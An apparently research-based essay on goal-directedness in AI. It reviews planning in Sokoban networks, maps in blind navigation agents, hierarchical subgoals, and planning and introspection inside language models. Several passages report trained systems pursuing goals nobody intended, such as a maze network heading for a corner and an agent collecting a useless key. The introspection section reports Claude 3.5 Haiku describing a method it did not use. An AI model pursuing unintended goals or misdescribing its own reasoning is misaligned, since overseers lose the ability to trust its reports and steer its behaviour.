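Ngo's two accounts of agency appear to disagree. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists six traits of goal-directedness, including coherence, or unity behind a single plan. Ngo's later work treats an agent as a coalition whose members keep bargaining. Muraven and Kulveit also regard conflict as normal.

Distinguishing an agent's plan from its motives resolves part of the disagreement. An agent with one body can't both walk down the corridor and stay at the machine, so it has to settle on one course of action at a time. Its motives can still conflict, just as ministers in a cabinet can argue and then carry out a single policy. Coherence in the 2020 sense allows such conflict as long as it doesn't keep reversing the plan.

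An agent can face trade-offs without having subgoals that conflict. The trade-offs come from the task, since flying further uses more energy however the drone works inside. An ideal planner with unlimited computation would score every complete plan by a single sum of coverage, energy and safety, and pick the best. It would not need one routine to increase coverage and another to reduce flying. Competing subgoals appear when an agent lacks the computation to evaluate complete plans, divides the work among parts that each pursue something simpler, and then has to reconcile their outputs.

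On this view, competition is a side effect of designing an agent to save computation, and the agent needs a way to settle it only for that reason. Internal competition should therefore diminish as agents get more computing power for the same tasks, since they can plan further as a whole. On Ngo's coalitional account, by contrast, conflict between goals may persist however much computing power the agent later acquires, if goals that gain influence early can lock in that influence.

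## Experiments on small trained networks

Proofs and design arguments don't establish what training produces, so researchers train networks small enough to examine closely, on tasks simple enough that they know what a good plan or map would look like. Some of the features they find arose in training, while designers built in others. Built-in features can be useful, but only features that arose in training are evidence of what training produces.

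### Planning without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for good play, but gave it no search procedure and no training in predicting the effects of its actions. It rivalled systems that had both, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to process the first position before moving. This behaviour suggested planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might also have produced it.

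Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The design therefore includes a place to store information about each square, but training determines what goes there.

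Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did much better than probes that used the board itself, so the network had probably computed most of the answer already. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

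To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent and 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

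| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely from one pattern to another, but the learned patterns did better on average in every layer.

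Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the network's plan without probes because 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan directly. For example, high activity in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to a random 37 of the 59 plan channels.

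They also worked out much of how the network makes its plan:

1. It marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend these stretches square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two paths for the same box remain, they suppress each other until only the stronger is left.

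The second step uses part of a world model, because the weights encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. This model arose in training, and we can trace its use in the weights, whereas the agents in Richens and colleagues' 20-state experiment had explicit models by design. To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level.

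The plan also predicts the agent's own moves, a narrow version of the third grade of self-in-world model. But these predictions come true because the agent follows the plan. Neither team reports any sign that the network represents its own mistakes.

In the fourth step, two ways of achieving the same subgoal compete, much as separate subgoals might. The first path to connect a box to a target tends to win. This is usually the shorter path, although the plan contains no estimate of path length. Separate subgoals conflict when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The network then keeps the later move in separate long-term channels, which are exempt from the suppression, until the first box has passed.

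The main findings hold up reasonably well. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of this design. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they still consider it an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment learns to plan. As far as either team reports, the plans are flat, consisting of single moves with nothing that works like an abstract action.

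### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input, including its own position. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received only the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its network was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and had no component designed to hold a map.

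The researchers thus gave the agent the first grade of self-in-world model, its location. They gave it no collision sensor, but a simple probe of its memory could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether its last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 percent. An agent can detect a collision when it tries to move forward and its position barely changes, but only if it has some information about what a forward move normally does. That information is a small part of the second grade, and the agent acquired it in training.

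The agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time in houses they had never entered. They scored 62.9 percent for efficiency, which compares the length of each route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and more memory improved results up to about 1,000 steps.

These results don't show that reaching the goal requires a map. Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple agent that headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way. It always reached the goal, with an efficiency of 46 percent, though an oracle indicated which way to turn at each wall. The trained agents were more efficient because of their memories.

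To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent walk to a goal and copied its final memory into a second agent trained to use such memories. The second agent made the same journey with 85 percent efficiency, about 13 points higher than with an empty memory, and did about as well in the opposite direction. It left out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never been. When the researchers moved an untrained network along the same path, its memories were no better than empty ones, so the ability to form useful memories came from training.

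They could also decode a rough floor plan from the agent's memory. The decoded plan overlapped with the true one by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for an untrained network. Places the agent had visited only on a detour were harder to recover, so the memory mostly kept what was relevant to the goal.

This map depended heavily on the training conditions. An agent trained in a single house memorized the shortest routes and failed every time in new houses. Agents with a depth camera showed no conclusive sign of a map, although a sighted agent from another team had an efficiency of 83 percent. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows simpler strategies. The sighted agents may have had maps that the decoder couldn't read, but their success is a reason not to assume that good navigation always produces a map like the blind agents'.

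Networks can develop even the first grade during training. Wijmans and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bruce and colleagues in which networks that learned to navigate a single environment also learned to work out where they were in it.

### Built-in self-models

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot they had designed to model its own body. The robot started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It generated many candidate models of its body, then made the movement for which their predictions differed most. It compared those predictions with its sensor readings, discarded the worse candidates and refined the better ones. After repeating this several times, it used the best model to find a way of walking in simulation before trying it in reality. When the researchers removed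 part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

This is the second grade, applied to a body that changes. The robot learned the model's content, but its designers provided the procedure for building and using it. The experiment is good evidence that a self-model can help a machine recover from damage that nobody anticipated.

A robot can recover from damage without a model of that damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could recover from a broken leg within about two minutes, without diagnosing what was wrong. They had used a simulation of the intact robot to compile a catalogue of thousands of gaits and their predicted speeds. The damaged robot tried promising gaits and adjusted the predictions after each trial, until it found a gait that worked well enough. It still depended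 on a model of its body, because the catalogue came from the simulation.

Nachkov (2024), in *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction*, built a self-model into SubjectZero, a program that plays the video game Pong. SubjectZero represents the ball and the two paddles, one of which is labelled as itself. One part of the network learns to locate these objects from examples that include their true positions. Another part predicts a signal for the state of the agent's "body". The signal is −1 if the ball has got past the agent's own paddle, 1 if it has got past the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. The program adds this prediction to its representation of its own paddle and plans by simulating possible futures.

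SubjectZero learned to play Pong and could locate itself accurately on the screen. But Pong hardly requires an explicit self-model, since MuZero, the earlier program SubjectZero is based on, plays such games without one. The body signal is also close to the game's reward by design, so it adds little that the agent wouldn't learn anyway.

Nachkov defines consciousness as the process of continuously relating what an agent senses to its representation of itself, and built SubjectZero to satisfy that definition. People who don't accept the definition have no reason to think SubjectZero is conscious, and its skill at Pong isn't evidence either way.

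### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

An old design for layered agents has several routines and a gate that chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes one robot controller that learned the gate while its routines were fixed, and another that learned the routines while its gate was fixed. The designers built the two levels into both controllers.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested whether information about subgoals can arise without such a design. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents, much as language models learn to predict the next word. In one environment, the expert moves around a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and has to visit colours in a particular order. The colours form four fixed pairs,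 each of which is a subgoal, and each training task is a sequence of three pairs. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot visits coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, and each colour is a subgoal. The networks received the expert's observations and actions, but no list of its subgoals.

The networks also learned to predict the next observation. When prediction counted for very little in training, some networks developed no usable representation of the subgoals, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this was specific to their environment.

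Probes of the grid network identified the expert's current subgoal with about 30 percent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 percent from the middle onwards, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing. An expert's first few steps often don't reveal where it is going, which helps explain why accuracy wasn't higher. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert got further.

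The researchers then trained one linear controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activity e in one layer to e + Ue at every step while its subgoal is current. The rest of the network stays unchanged. They trained the controllers on examples with labelled subgoals, then switched them on in the right order for a longer task with six pairs of colours. None of the transitions between pairs in this task had occurred in training. The network still had a high success rate, and the controllers worked best in its middle layers. The same controller could stay on for a whole subgoal, and the later layers turned its effect into the moves each position required.

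In that experiment, people supplied the labels and decided when to switch. Kobayashi and colleagues next added a second network, the metacontroller, to do both jobs. It reads the first network's activity and produces a code z that determines the controller. A gate β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old code to replace at each step t:

z(t) = β(t) × new code + (1 − β(t)) × z(t − 1)

A β of 0 keeps the old controller on, and a β of 1 replaces it with a new one. The metacontroller learned by improving the first network's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. During training it had access to the whole recording, including later steps. Although no term in the training objective directly rewarded infrequent switching, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

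The researchers built in the gate, but its timing and the meaning of the codes arose in training. A code that stays on until the gate replaces it is much like an option, with its own routine and stopping condition. But individual codes were less reliable than the timing. When the researchers switched on the code for a colour in new situations, the robot reached that colour 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without the code. For a transition absent from training, the figures were 24 and 10 percent.

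Finally, they used the codes to learn the longer tasks from reward, a method they call internal RL. A new policy learns which code to choose, while the first network and the gate stay fixed. Reward comes only after the whole sequence is complete. If the first network samples its moves one at a time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate, and every method they compared it with failed to learn the task within a million episodes.

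One of the failed versions chose a new code at every step. It succeeded relatively often at first but didn't improve, which suggests that keeping a code for longer makes it easier to learn which choices led to the reward. Whether the components produced useful levels also depended on the training procedure. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of first training one and freezing it, the gate usually switched once at the beginning and never again, and internal RL failed.

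The tasks were already hierarchical, so the experiment doesn't show that levels arise whatever the task. Kobayashi and colleagues also gave the robot's expert directions for the best route across the grid, so it only had to learn how to move its legs to follow them. Moreover, predicting an expert's actions requires inferring the expert's subgoal, which learning from one's own rewards may not. The findings support the narrower claim that prediction alone can recover a hierarchy already present in the behaviour.

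### How much of the benefit is exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why built-in levels help, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze or pushes blocks. In their main hierarchical agent, a higher policy chose a target location every ten steps and a lower policy tried to reach it. This agent did well, while agents without such levels made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

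One possible reason is that it is easier to learn which locations are worth reaching than which joint movements are worth making. To test this, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat agent on experience that was 70 percent its own and 30 percent the hierarchical agent's. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps. The flat agent could therefore learn the tasks once it had useful experience to learn from.

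They then gave flat agents two better ways of exploring. In the first, the agent switches at random every few steps between a policy that seeks reward and one that walks to random locations. In the second, it switches at random among five reward-seeking policies. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, though not the same three.

These methods work partly because the agent sticks to one behaviour for a while. If a robot picks a new random direction for every one-metre step, it will typically be about 10 metres from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it will typically be about 32 metres away, with a better chance of having found something useful.

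The random switching happens only while the agent gathers experience. Levels, or a simple substitute for them, can therefore make a task learnable even when the finished policy doesn't need them. This fits the theory, since an agent that can observe the full state of its environment can always act optimally with a flat policy. So even if levels helped to train an agent, we can't infer that the agent has levels inside it.

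Both the hierarchical agent and the flat agents it was compared with performed worse when Nachum and colleagues combined each agent's policies into one network with several outputs. So dividing the work among separate networks can help even if no network sets goals for another.

The study covered two types of hierarchical design and one kind of robot, and it didn't test whether levels help an agent transfer its skills to new tasks. But a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone, which Nachum and colleagues cite, had also identified exploration as a key benefit of options. It found that flat agents could get most of the other benefits by storing past experience and learning from it repeatedly.

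Kobayashi and colleagues didn't compare internal RL with these flat exploration methods, so it's unclear how well the flat methods would do on their tasks. Exploration may not fully explain their results, because the version that changed its code at every step found some successes but still failed to learn from them.

### A network drawn to two places

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, and always put the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Both tendencies led to the same area in training, so the rewards never determined which one the network should follow when they conflict.

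By the usual test, a rat that runs to where the water used to be is following a habit. The network is harder to classify. It isn't repeating a fixed route, because it can find its way towards the corner through a maze it has never seen, but it still goes there when the cheese is somewhere else.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese forks from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, which is also the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy using three distances: cheese to corner, fork to cheese along the path, and fork to cheese in a straight line.

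The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. Cheese seems to attract the network more strongly when it is close in a straight line. This would be odd if the network were comparing the lengths of the two routes, since it can't move through walls. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes.

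About halfway through the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network to a high value often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well.

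The researchers also calculated how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the activity made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference produced both effects at once, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate.

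This is good evidence that one network can contain more than one goal and that circumstances affect which one wins. But the cheese and the corner aren't subgoals in the strict sense, because the network doesn't pursue either as a means to another goal. The experiments don't show how the network settles the conflict. The stronger attraction could win without any part of the network comparing the value of the two destinations.

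### One module for each need

Dulberg and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a conflict between goals in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, whereas the conflict in the maze arose by accident during training. Their agents had to keep several internal quantities near their ideal levels, as an animal does with energy and water. Some agents had a separate module for each need, which learned the value of each action for that need alone. Others had a single network that learned from one overall measure of success. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the modules as competing only when the agent selects an action.

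The modular agents explored without any added mechanism for it, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their needs in balance more successfully as the number of needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the better performance to the exploration and to more efficient representations. The exploration probably arises because an unmet need gains influence and leads the agent to places it would otherwise have no reason to visit. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), found that modular agents also needed less experience to learn.

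These results give some support to Muraven's proposal to build agents with competing goals, but they concern adaptability and don't test his claim that such agents would be safer. They are also some evidence against the idea that an agent with many goals works best when one integrated system handles them all. However, the researchers supplied both the needs and the division into modules, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single network would develop similar modules if it trained for longer or on harder problems.

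### From small networks to large ones

Finding a feature in one trained network proves that training can produce it, and tracing the mechanism can show how the network uses it. The finding is much weaker evidence about what another network contains. With a camera, the blind agents might not have needed their maps, and changing the order of training removed Kobayashi and colleagues' useful levels.

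Large language models train on a much wider range of tasks than these networks, which should make any one shortcut less useful, but they also have many more parameters in which to store shortcuts. It's hard to predict which of these differences matters more, so researchers have to examine the large models themselves. So far, their explanations of those models have been less complete. Taufeeque and colleagues based much of their account on the network's weights, which are the same for every position on the board. They point out that some of the most detailed explanations of language models are valid only for the prompts that researchers examined.

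## What is found inside language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates this list and can draw on information from earlier tokens. During most of its training, the model predicts text that people have already written, so its outputs have no consequences for it to plan around. But the same model can work as an agent if developers let it choose actions and feed the results back as new text.

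### A model that walks around a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested such an agent using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The agent's goal was to reach a particular square on a grid. At each turn it received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, reasoned in writing, and moved one square up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

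The model chose one of the best possible moves 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves were wrong in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model responded to the layout rather than just following a habit such as preferring to go right.

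Arghal and colleagues always showed the model the whole grid, partly because language models, even the most advanced, did badly and often retraced their steps when they saw only part of the grid. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model remembers what it can no longer see.

In one variant, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in every run, and at least 98.6 percent of its moves were optimal at each stage. Fetching the key is a subgoal because the key is useful only for opening the door. But the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and a sequence of three stages doesn't require layered subgoals.

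### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then made the key useless. In one variant, they removed the door but kept the key. In another, two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them. They compared this second variant with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
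| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Useless key on one of two paths | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

On the grid without a door, the model made few bad moves, and 75 percent of them were towards the key. Random mistakes alone would lead towards the key about half the time, because every step on a grid takes the agent either closer to a given square or further from it.

The lower success rate with a key on one path could easily be due to chance, because two sets of 100 runs often differ by four percentage points. The model's choice of path is stronger evidence, because a model equally likely to take either path would very rarely collect the key in as many as 67 of 100 runs.

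Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training, since keys mean progress in many games. This would make the key a competing goal. It would be a competing subgoal only if the model pursued it as a means to something else, such as opening a door it expected to find. The prompt explained doors, so the model might well have expected one, in which case it was planning sensibly from a false belief.

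Alternatively, the key could be a distraction that makes some moves slightly more likely, without the model ever pursuing it. The test that psychologists use to separate goals from habits would help tell which it is. A model with the subgoal of getting the key should walk around a new wall to reach it, and should stop heading for it once the prompt states that there are no doors. A distraction's effect would probably weaken with distance, as the cheese's did in the maze network, and might persist despite that statement. I think distraction is the simpler explanation, especially as the model tended to move towards the key even in runs where it never collected it.

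### A blurred map and a short plan

Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal map by recording the model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use this activity and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and 75.7 percent on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, was right 39.1 percent of the time on the same grids.

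The decoded maps usually marked the goal and the agent in their true squares, but also in several squares around them. The best single guess was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids. The maps showed walls much less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but their linear probe couldn't have marked scattered walls even if the model stored every wall in the simplest possible form. On any one grid, the model's activity stays the same and only the two coordinates change, so a linear probe can only divide the grid into regions with straight edges.

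The non-linear probe has a different weakness. It has over a thousand units of its own, so it may build part of the map itself by combining facts that the model never combines. Its success still shows that the model's activity carries information about where things are, because the probe isn't given the grid.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's moves fitted the decoded maps. On average, 82.5 percent did, slightly fewer than fitted the real grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. They infer that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal. This is plausible, but some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in open areas.

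Finally, Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary causal interventions, replacing some of the model's activity with activity from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Replacing one layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The researchers therefore leave open whether the model uses the information that their probes found.

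The model's activity also showed signs of plans. A decoder trained to predict the model's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time from activity before the reasoning, and 66.5 percent of the time from activity after it. Over the same period, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 percent. For sequences of five or more moves, activity from before the reasoning gave better predictions, though the decoder still got only 7.3 percent of five-move sequences completely right.

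Random guessing would get about 0.1 percent of those sequences right, but that is too low a baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. If one route in six began with five identical moves, a decoder that identified only the first move and repeated it would get about 7 percent right. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had planned five separate moves.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's activity around the next move. The model may still have the map, since it can draw on the grid and its own written reasoning from earlier tokens without copying them to the last one.

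### Words chosen in advance

Rhyme is a convenient test for plans that a model doesn't write down, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes couplets. They trained a second network to imitate the model's computations using 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept.

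In the researchers' main example, the first line of a poem ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and usually wrote a line in which the word made sense.

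The planned word is good evidence of a subgoal that nobody gave the model, because it completes the rhyme and influences the steps that lead to it. "Rabbit" and "habit" also competed to complete the same rhyme, much as rival paths for one box compete in the Sokoban network. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that earlier studies were too quick to infer a plan whenever a future word could be read from a model's internal state. The future outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are easy to predict, but the program doesn't need to plan. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word causes it both to output that word later (forward planning) and to prepare for the word (backward planning).

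The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, and it could choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it anticipated "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, and did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the coming word. The models in between often failed, but they improved greatly when the researchers made those features five times as strong. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested. Steering a model towards a particular noun also changed the article before it.

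The Qwen models did much less planning for rhymes. The largest one normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words it wrote before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. It typically wrote most of the second line without planning a particular ending, then used the first line again near the end to get the rhyme sound.

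Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's output. Their probes could read a couplet's coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, because those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

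Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses such a plan. Hanna and Ameisen think these models learn to plan piecemeal, in the situations where planning most improves their predictions, rather than developing one general planner. They also say that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the right next word even after a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may create more.

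None of these experiments clearly shows levels of subgoals. The closest evidence comes from the couplet, where the features for "rabbit" activated features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". The small networks that predict an expert's actions remain better evidence that training can produce reusable routines.

### Detecting injected concepts

A model can choose a rhyme in advance without having any information about how it works. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested more directly whether models can report on their own activity:

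1. He recorded a model's activity when the prompt asked about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept.
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In some trials he added the pattern to one layer of the model, and in others he added nothing.
4. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept, and did so before the concept had appeared in its answer.

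The last condition prevents a model from succeeding just by reading its own output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Neither it nor any other production model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

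In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model tended to call the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if he had also injected the matching concept into its activity before that answer. Its reply therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

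Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated how detection works in open models. The table gives results for Gemma3-27B.

| Version | Strength of injection | Detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | up to 4 | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After chat training | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| After chat training | 4 | about 39% | 0% |
| After chat training, with refusals suppressed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

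Before chat training, the model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some, so it couldn't detect them. Chat training gave it this ability but also seems to have taught it to deny having thoughts, which would explain why suppressing its refusals increased detection so much.

Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, is available in versions from each stage of its training. Accurate detection first appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs, the detection rate was about 14 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. The difference disappeared when they shuffled which answer in each pair counted as better.

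Nayebi sees this as support for his theory because he argues that training for long-term goals should produce introspection. DPO is a poor example of such training, since it compares single answers and doesn't require the model to pursue a goal over many steps. Macar and colleagues also found that training on pairs from any one subject area was enough to produce some detection. The ability seems more likely to be a by-product of learning to compare answers than a result of the demands of long tasks.

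The researchers also traced how the model detects injections. Certain features, which they call gates, are active by default and promote the answer "no". A very large number of weaker features respond to injections in different directions and together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

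This separation may explain some of the mistakes in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but named the wrong concept. Some of this detection may have a simpler cause, which is that the injection makes the model assign low probability to the ordinary text of the prompt. Another critic, Godet, found that injections made a Mistral model more likely to answer yes even when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3, but also found detection above chance in a version of the task that didn't involve yes or no.

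The experiments establish that these models can sometimes report a fact about their own activity, and that the activity itself causes the report. This falls well short of a self-in-world model of the third grade, which would let a model predict how it will choose, err or be changed. In one case, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into Opus 4.1, and the model answered that it detected nothing, then remarked that the ocean was calm. A model that could predict the effect of the injection might have kept the ocean out of its answer.

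Lindsey also points out that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents the state as its own. The mechanism could be a narrow detector of unusual activity. Models can also give fluent but wrong descriptions of themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

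### Shared features and a shared workspace

Using the same internal components for many tasks could be a step towards an integrated representation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms found using an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The model also used the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in sums, astronomical tables and the dates of journal volumes.

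But components can be shared without a shared description of the situation, just as two mechanics can use the same kind of spanner without either knowing what the other is repairing.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something closer to a shared description in Anthropic's models. Their method measures how a small change to the activity h at token t affects the activity in the final layer, at that token and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer:

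J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

They multiply the current activity by J, then apply the model's usual step for turning final activity into word scores. This produces a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity made up of a few such word patterns.

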